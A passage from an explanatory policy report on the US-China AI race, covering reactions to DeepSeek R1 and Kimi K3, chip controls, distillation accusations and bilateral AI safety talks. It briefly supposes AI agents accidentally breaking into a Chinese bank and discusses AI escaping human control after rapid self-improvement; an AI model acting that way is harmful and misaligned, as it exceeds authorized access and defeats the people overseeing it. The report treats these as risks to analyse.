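finishes first. If one team has a skill of 8 and the other has 5, the stronger team can take almost 3 units of caution and still win, even against a rival that takes none. If both have a skill of 8, any caution could cost a team the race. This supports Anthropic's case for a large lead. But the model also suggests that teams can become less careful when they learn how close their rivals are, so alarm about a shrinking lead could itself be dangerous.

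Critics mainly object that people who want a lead badly enough will give up caution to get it. Rendall and colleagues argue that building very powerful AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race leaves less time to work out how to control AI and draws money and researchers away from that work. It also makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research and, by encouraging secrecy, for the public to debate the risks. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues count people losing control of AI altogether as one of three risks of a race, along with defeat and war.

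Aschenbrenner had argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do more safety work at the critical time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because this assumes a government that cares about safety, and they see little sign of one in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home as well as protect the country from one abroad.

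The record so far is mixed. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale in April 2026, which was easier because no Chinese company could offer an equivalent. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. But American companies have been some months ahead for years, and they have mostly used that lead to keep releasing better models.

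If American companies extend their lead by working faster and testing less, they give up the caution that a lead would otherwise allow. Restricting China's access to chips can extend the lead without requiring American companies to hurry, though it gives Beijing a reason to hurry and to distrust any American proposal on safety. Chip controls are therefore the better way to gain time, provided that someone uses the time for safety work and the controls don't make cooperation impossible.

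Some cooperation would make sense whichever country led, because neither government wants the other to lose control of a powerful AI system. Rendall and colleagues compare this cooperation to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The two countries could share methods for keeping AI under control in the same way, though some of these methods might also make a rival's models more useful.

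### Talks since the Beijing summit

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the Geneva meeting stalled. They want both sides to send technical experts along with senior officials next time, and they recommend a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and open-source policy.

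Trump and Xi agreed to a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had just exposed serious weaknesses in the software of banks and other companies, and Bessent wanted a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials also thought the talks could teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

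Kimi K3 came out two months later, and American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Five days after the launch, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the talks would still go ahead. The dispute probably made them more contentious. By September, protecting intellectual property was expected to be near the top of the agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models, according to Asia Times. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, whereas Bessent had said in May that China was interested in talking because America was ahead.

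Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit that week to set up a channel for such incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

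Amodei had asked the Security Council for more that same week. He suggested starting with limits that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's compliance, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which are easier to agree on because neither side has to give anything up.

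In mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter in an emergency. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese bank, a warning within an hour might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack, but only if the person who received it understood it and could reach someone in charge.

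Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." The agreement he described is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how each could check the other's compliance. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's general call to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement.

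The United States and China kept competing while they negotiated. In September, Xi had wanted looser chip controls, but three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened them, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition," and that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

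## The "wake-up call" in American politics

Bessent threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions two months before he proposed that the United States and China warn each other of AI incidents. Kimi K3 had just come out, and people in Washington and Silicon Valley were treating it as proof that the United States had made a serious mistake, though they disagreed about what the mistake was. Alarm over DeepSeek's R1, which Trump called a "wake-up call," had set off much the same argument eighteen months earlier.

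### What the phrase claims

A politician who calls a Chinese model a wake-up call is usually claiming that something has happened, such as the release of R1, that Americans had been complacent, that somebody in particular is to blame, and that the speaker can supply a remedy. The phrase itself expresses only the first two claims, so politicians who want opposite policies can all use it.

"Sputnik moment" is a stronger claim than "wake-up call," which only requires the rival to be closer than people thought. The Soviet Union put its satellite into orbit before the United States had launched one, so the comparison suggests that the rival was first. R1 roughly matched a model OpenAI was already selling, and K3 trailed two American models overall. An arms race, in which each country builds more because the other does, can go on for decades without a surprising event or anyone at home being at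 fault.

People use "wake-up call" and "Sputnik moment" loosely. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, argues against a crackdown on Chinese models, though a Sputnik comparison usually comes with a call to mobilize. Anthropic has used "wake-up call" for its own Claude Mythos Preview, so the term isn't limited to Chinese developments.

### Trump and Congress on DeepSeek

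Trump made the "wake-up call" remark to House Republicans in Florida on 27 January 2025, the day of Nvidia's record loss. Nolan's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* reports that Trump said the release should remind American industries to be "laser-focused" on competing to win. In the speech, he also called a faster and cheaper way of building AI "a positive" and hoped Americans would reach the same solution without "spending billions and billions" of dollars.

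The two remarks are consistent if the complacency he meant was wasteful spending. He was addressing companies, and he didn't ask for action against DeepSeek. But six days earlier he had presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to spend $500 billion on data centers. In the Florida speech he also promised tariffs on foreign-made chips, which would have made American AI more expensive. Newspapers mostly repeated the phrase "wake-up call", and anyone who read only that would have thought he was more worried than he sounded.

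The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had a similarly two-sided reaction. On 24 January he called R1 "a profound gift to the world" because DeepSeek had published the weights, and on 26 January he called it "AI's Sputnik moment." His firm invests in many start-ups that would benefit from good free models.

In Congress, members of both parties mostly blamed weak chip controls. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill within days to cut off nearly all AI trade and research with China. In February he and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked for tighter limits on Nvidia's sales. The House Select Committee's April report on DeepSeek was also bipartisan. Its sponsors were the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi (South Asian Herald, *Congressional Report Flags China’s DeepSeek AI as Major U.S. National Security Threat*). According to CyberScoop,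 they wanted stronger export controls and plans in case the controls failed.

Nvidia drew the opposite lesson. A spokesperson told Nolan that DeepSeek's work showed what was possible with chips that fully complied with the export rules. Nvidia wanted to keep selling those chips, but if it was right, better enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented R1, and Congress would have needed stricter rules to stop it.

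OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 "impressive" and said the company would bring forward some of its own releases. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and it released gpt-oss in August. OpenAI had also cited Chinese competition in March, when it asked the White House to override state AI laws and protect its right to train on copyrighted material, though those requests had little to do with how DeepSeek had built R1.

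### What followed the DeepSeek alarm

The quickest response was to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Texas did this on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The Navy and NASA also told their staff not to use it. These bans are the clearest effect of the alarm, because they named DeepSeek and nobody had been planning them before R1. They were also easy, since many governments had already banned TikTok from their devices. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems as part of the annual defense policy law.

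The bans were a sensible way to keep official data off Chinese servers, but Trump had asked for American companies to become more competitive, and the bans did nothing to help with that.

DeepSeek probably influenced parts of the AI Action Plan of July 2025, such as its support for American open-weight models and its instruction to CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. But the plan, which also promised fewer regulations and faster construction of data centers, would have existed without DeepSeek. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI rules, and he ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before his "wake-up call" speech and the stock-market crash.

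Chip policy both tightened and loosened. In April 2025, the administration required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Biden's officials had considered this before R1, so the alarm may have hastened the requirement but wasn't its origin. Congress's report can't have caused it either, because the committee released the report on 16 April, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, and Nvidia had disclosed the requirement the day before.

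The restriction lasted about three months. In July, the administration told Nvidia it would grant licenses, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December, less than a year after DeepSeek prompted the wake-up call, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent. The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, and better than the H800s on which DeepSeek had trained V3.

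Huang and others argued for selling American technology to Chinese companies. They said the companies would stay dependent on it if they could buy it, and would build their own if they couldn't. The committee had looked at the same Chinese model and had recommended against such sales.

### Who was to blame for K3

David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House and was still advising Trump from outside, was among the first to react in July 2026. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, as quoted in *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026). He blamed American regulation and called for "permissionless innovation," which would let companies build and release models without needing approval. Constantin reports that Khosla blamed immigration policy and that Marcus, who questioned American spending on AI, wanted a congressional investigation.

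Within a week, Sacks was trying to calm people down. "The Kimi Panic needs to stop," he wrote, and Trump's "light-touch regulatory approach is working," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides over*. He had gone from saying the United States was losing the race to saying it was winning, but he still advised against regulation. He could reply that both posts were warnings about future rules. Even so, K3 can't have convinced him to oppose regulation, since he drew the same conclusion from opposite readings of it.

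American regulation was also heavier than Sacks suggested. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest American models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that report, says the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system for American models, whose rules the administration had not published. The controls on American models had started before K3 and tightened after it, instead of giving way to the permissionless innovation Sacks wanted.

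Trump does not seem to have said anything about K3 like his remark about DeepSeek, but Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of theft. Bessent said on television that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft," and later wrote that sanctions and blacklisting "will be on the table." *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Bessent and the reply from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called open models like Kimi "excellent" and urged Americans to embrace them.

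Other Americans were more worried about the response to K3 than about K3 itself. On 22 July, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that cutting them off from foreign models would act as "a tax on intelligence." Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Nearly everyone in this argument stood to make or lose money from its outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a ban on cheap Chinese rivals would have helped them. The start-ups wanted to keep their own costs down, and Huang sells the chips that run open models.

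Warren blamed the Commerce Department, and on 23 July she demanded documents about a gap in the chip rules. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) describes the gap. Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC. In January 2025, the Biden administration responded by telling chip manufacturers to presume they needed a license to export such chips unless they had checked the customer. That presumption relied on a worldwide license requirement, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing later in 2025. Warren's letter came a week after K3, but the gap was more than a year old and was not specific to Moonshot.

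Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, were investigating American companies that use Chinese models. In April, they singled out Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for building products on what they called "Chinese Communist AI models," according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Slashdot reported that, a week before K3 came out, an aide said they were also asking whether the United States had a good enough strategy for open-weight models. On 31 July, the chairmen said the investigation was continuing.

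| Speaker | Date | Who or what is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | January 2025 | American companies that spent too much and competed too little | Compete harder and copy the cheaper methods |
| Hawley and Warren | February 2025 | Weak limits on chip sales | Tighter limits |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | State AI laws and copyright claims | Federal rules that override them |
| Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | April 2025 | DeepSeek and weak export controls | Stronger controls, and plans in case they fail |
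| Moolenaar and Garbarino | From April 2026 | American companies that use Chinese models | American open-weight models and closer tracking of Chinese ones |
| Sacks | July 2026 | Regulation, then also the closed laboratories | No new rules, and no ban on open models |
| Khosla | July 2026 | Immigration policy | Easier immigration for researchers, by implication |
| Marcus | July 2026 | American spending on AI | A congressional investigation |
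| Bessent and Kratsios | July 2026 | Theft by Moonshot | Possible sanctions and blacklisting |
| Huang | July 2026 | Attempts to shut China out | Embrace open models |
| Warren | July 2026 | The Commerce Department | Close gaps in the chip rules |

Some of these explanations could be true together. The United States might have bad immigration policy and leaky chip controls. But K3 alone is weak evidence for most of them. Evidence supports an explanation only to the extent that it was more likely if the explanation is true:

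odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(K3 | explanation true) / P(K3 | explanation false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 50 percent chance that American rules were holding back American companies. They think K3, the appearance of a Chinese model that comes close to the American ones, had a 60 percent chance of happening if the rules were holding companies back and a 50 percent chance if they weren't. K3 should then raise their odds from 1 to 1.2, which means their belief that the rules were holding companies back rises from 50 percent to about 55 percent. Chinese models had been getting close to the frontier for years under very different American policies, so a large change of mind about any one policy would be hard to justify.

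The accusation of theft is easier to test, because it says something specific about how Moonshot built the model.

### The accusations against Moonshot

In a post on X on 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of buying servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models." The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" and switching its means of access to avoid detection. He accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly.

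He published no evidence for either accusation. Nvidia and Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment, and neither had publicly addressed the chip accusation by 28 July. Moonshot denies distilling American models.

Because of the timing, AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot could have used Fable 5 for K3, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most. That is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch on Fable's outputs, but might be enough to use them in the last stages of training, when a developer teaches a nearly finished model to write code or use tools. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models. Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing so earlier in the year.

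The accusation became more credible in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named Moonshot as one of six Chinese developers that had distilled American models. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. It also says DeepSeek used distillation to train V3 and R1, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own account. These claims are about a general practice, and outsiders still can't tell how much of K3 came from Fable 5.

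The chip accusation was awkward for the administration that made it. If Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, the Commerce Department had failed to keep them from a Chinese company. Warren and other Democrats were making roughly that argument. In November, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of ignoring other agencies' warnings about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* also cites reports that the department had suspended its investigation of Megaspeed after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel. Huang has since told Congress that Nvidia broke no trade laws, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

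Both accusations also undermine the simpler version of the wake-up call, that K3 shows American research is complacent. If the company needed American chips and models to build K3, the United States is bad at keeping its technology to itself, and it needs better enforcement more than deregulation or higher spending.

### What Washington had adopted by December 2026

Four days after K3's launch, Axios reported that officials were considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Most of the ideas were old. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarizes the Axios report, the Commerce Department had considered blacklisting several Chinese laboratories in 2025. Officials had also discussed security warnings, supply-chain rules against Chinese open models, and an executive order to make American companies that host those models liable if somebody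 compromised them. These proposals had stalled because other officials feared they would hurt innovation.

By July, several of the officials who opposed restrictions had left, and Chinese models had improved. K3 gave the remaining officials a reason to try again. One source told Axios that they wanted something "slower and more durable" than a ban. Sources also said that the big AI companies or their allies had been proposing limits on open models every few months, so a new Chinese release, whatever it contained, was likely to coincide with one.

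| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Connection to K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting Chinese laboratories for distillation | Threatened, apparently not done | Considered in 2025 |
| Liability for American hosts | Not adopted | Proposed and shelved before K3 |
| Supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | Not adopted | Drafted and shelved before K3 |
| Limits on government purchases | Partial | The Pentagon's DeepSeek ban dates from 2025 |
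| Official advisory on distillation | Issued in September | Perhaps hastened; Kratsios had been pressing the issue since April |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November | Probably influenced by K3 |
| Licenses for Chinese use of American chips abroad | In force since 19 November | Perhaps hastened; the gap was already well known |
| Blacklisting Megaspeed and related companies | Adopted in November | From an investigation opened in 2024 |

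*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had neither blacklisted a Chinese laboratory over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. American companies did more. Anthropic, for example, added technical protections that month to make its models harder to copy. In August, the White House had also left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*), although such a list creates few obligations.

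Blacklisting might not have achieved much anyway. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, when Biden was still president and R1 had not come out, but many American developers still adopted its GLM-5.2 in 2026. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips, and sanctions could keep American investors out of it, but neither would remove K3 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

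The strictest new measures concerned chips. November's licensing requirement for foreign data centers covers the kind of access Kratsios had described in Thailand, so K3 may have made the rule more urgent. But the rule came four months later, during a scandal about Nvidia and Megaspeed that had led to new demands for a tougher policy on China. Outsiders cannot tell whether K3 or the scandal mattered more.

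The listing of Megaspeed has an even weaker connection to K3. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that in May 2025, fourteen months before the alarm, American officials asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. It also describes one of the seven blacklisted companies as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The official reason was a "significant risk" of diverting chips, and the rule contains no claim that any had been diverted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

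In November, Trump administration officials considered making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. They wanted to discourage such use without rules that might anger industry or Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. Under a disclosure requirement, Airbnb would have to say on its website that its customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that it runs mostly American models, and runs the Chinese ones only through American providers. Disclosure would be more useful to customers if it also covered where the model runs. Reuters had also found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

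Congress had mostly investigated. Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced a bill against model theft before K3's launch, according to Pixelmind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Moolenaar and Garbarino's report, published on 20 November, makes the fullest case for the charge of complacency, using Huawei as its example. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think that the same thing is happening with Chinese models, and that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower because companies can rename it and build it into other products.

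Hacking had become their main reason for urgency. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen concluded that the United States could no longer safely assume a six-month lead in hacking. The one-month difference is less serious than the public release of Z.ai's weights, because Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview.

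The chairmen's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, because they found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. They also want to find out which models American companies use, share information about threats, punish illicit distillation and work with allies. Neither they nor the administration had obtained a general ban. In late November, an American company could still legally build a product on K3 without telling its customers.

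## Whether the race framing is accurate

Sacks, Khosla, Warren and Bessent blamed different people for K3, but participants in the Washington debate mostly assumed that the United States and China are in the same race. The two countries clearly compete over AI. Calling that competition a race also implies that they want the same thing from AI and that one of them can win for good, which is less clear.

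### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the most alarming version of the race story, in which China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance, is false. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concluded that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," as Rendall and colleagues quote him.

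Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, set out the evidence in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and doubted that current methods would be enough. China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal. They wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports, and there was no sign of a huge state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to AGI was between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification."

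In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an American government body, recommended that Congress create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

Evidence for the race framing includes China's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh once gave such goals some weight, writing with Cave in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that race talk reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling senior officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies." In April 2025, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and urged senior officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party newspaper *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition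 among major powers."

These are the speakers' own words, but none of the passages mentions superintelligence, and the official headline on Xi's 2025 speech called for self-reliance, practical applications and "orderly development." According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's AI+ Initiative also never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI," which could describe a tool for factories and hospitals.

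Chinese companies sound much more like American ones. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. A month earlier, the state-controlled Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years.

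Transformer objects that Chinese companies invest only a fraction of what American ones do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This evidence is ambiguous because a company that can't buy enough chips will spend less on them however badly it wants AGI. Better evidence against the race framing is that Beijing has not gathered the country's chips in a few laboratories, which a government short of chips would have a strong reason to do if it believed it was in a race to superintelligence.

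| Claim | Public evidence for it | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing wants China to lead the world in AI | Strong | Not much; Beijing has said so since 2017 |
| Leading Chinese companies want to build AGI | Strong, at least in what they say | Spending closer to American levels |
| Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence first | Weak | Pooled chips, tight secrecy or a target date in a national plan |

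Believers in the race can reply, correctly, that a secret program wouldn't appear in a published plan, but a program big enough to overtake the American laboratories would need an enormous number of chips, which are hard to hide. Their better reply is that Beijing's goals may not matter much. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, so if American companies built superintelligence, Chinese companies might do so soon afterwards without any national plan. Beijing could also change its mind. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before OpenAI's agents could do nearly half of the shorter research tasks its staff gave them, and Chinese advisers who thought AGI was far off may be less sure now.

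Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Beijing hasn't been racing to build superintelligence, but that doesn't mean the United States would be safe if it slowed down.

### Is there a finish line?

Most technologies have no point at which one country wins. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* allows one exception, in which AI improves itself so quickly that the first country to cross some threshold wins. But according to the essay, people who expect this usually also expect the AI to escape human control, in which case that country wouldn't win anything.

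Ó hÉigeartaigh, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, also says it is plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees with the alarmists more about what China is doing than about what AI might eventually make possible. A more skeptical commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely and notes that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

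"Arms race" is a poor name for the whole competition. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term because AI has so many civilian uses, though they accept that there could be an arms race in military AI.

Countries can also race when it is against their own interests. worldspiritsockpuppet's *AI as a Trojan horse race* argues that although AI developers are all going fast, this doesn't show that going fast is good for them, even selfishly.

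Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values coming first at 100, coming second at *S*, and a disaster that ruins everyone at 0. If it is careful, the chance of disaster is 5 percent, and otherwise it has an even chance of coming first. If it rushes, the chance of disaster is 25 percent, and otherwise it comes first 70 percent of the time. The two choices are worth

careful: 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *S*)

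rushing: 0.75 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × *S*)

Rushing is better, by 52.5 to 47.5, if second place is worth nothing, but being careful is better, by 66.5 to 61.5, if second place is worth 40. The two are equal when *S*, the value of second place, is 20. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be to come second. An official who says nothing else would matter if China won is assuming that *S* is about zero, but most of the losses examined so far, though serious, are nowhere near that bad.

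### Who gains from the race story

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gives a history of how American companies have invoked the AI race with China. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly warned intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI was then winning Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI.

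The argument also came up in debates over regulation. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by use. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer there was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

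Transformer is not neutral. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Transformer's editor and two researchers, one of them Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer's main funder also supported CSET and RAND, research organizations that the article says helped shape the Biden administration's approach to China. The article discloses these connections, and most of its examples come from testimony, advertisements and other public records that readers can check.

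Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how companies and politicians use the race framing. He calls the resulting belief, that a country must give up safety rules to win, the "Regulation Sacrifice." For the sacrifice to make sense, the lead gained must last, the rules must slow companies substantially, and the extra speed must do more for national security than the lost safeguards would have.

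Abiri disputes all three. He argues against a lasting lead by citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Percentages like these are unreliable, but a lag of four to eight months supports him almost as well. His claim that good rules often help innovation is weaker because, as he notes, much of the research is about environmental rules. A long safety review may hurt an AI company trying to release a model every few months more than emissions limits hurt carmakers.

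He also finds a milder version of the sacrifice in China. In July 2023, Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, partly to help its companies, though it kept strict controls on content. In the United States, the race argument doesn't always persuade lawmakers. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, after supporters warned that China would otherwise pull ahead, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

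A company that profits from a claim may be right, but it would probably say the same thing if it were wrong. Suppose a lobbyist would warn about China 95 percent of the time if the threat were serious and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought a serious threat was 50 percent likely should raise that estimate to only about 51 percent after hearing the warning. The lobbyist's motive is a reason to ignore the warning, but not to think that China is harmless.

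The same test applies to people who play the danger down. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world." The company would have an interest in saying this however dangerous Chinese models were. Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed two American models deserves more weight because it went against the company's interest. The Trump administration's decisions are informative for a similar reason. Rendall and colleagues argue that Washington has repeatedly loosened chip controls, including on the H200, and so has not consistently behaved like a government in a race.

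### Sputnik, the missile gap and Japan's computers

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The United States has had several such alarms about technology, which went wrong in different ways.

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that it had overtaken them in science and could now hit their cities with nuclear missiles. The Soviet rocket could carry a warhead to the United States, but very few were ready to fire. The United States was close behind, and launched its own satellite less than four months later. In 1958, Washington set up NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and passed a law that put federal money into science and language teaching. Much of that spending was valuable even though the fear behind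 it was exaggerated. The comparison with Chinese AI fails partly because Sputnik was of no use to Americans, whereas a company like DoorDash can cut its costs by using a Chinese model from Moonshot.

After Sputnik, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and the feared Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap." The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's administration went ahead with a large buildup anyway, and the Soviet Union later built up its own force.

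A Chinese model's capabilities are much easier to check than a count of hidden missiles, because CAISI can run the model and publish the scores. The comparison to the missile gap fits better for things outsiders can't see, such as unreleased models and Beijing's intentions. Officials and companies who claim inside knowledge of those can exaggerate most easily.

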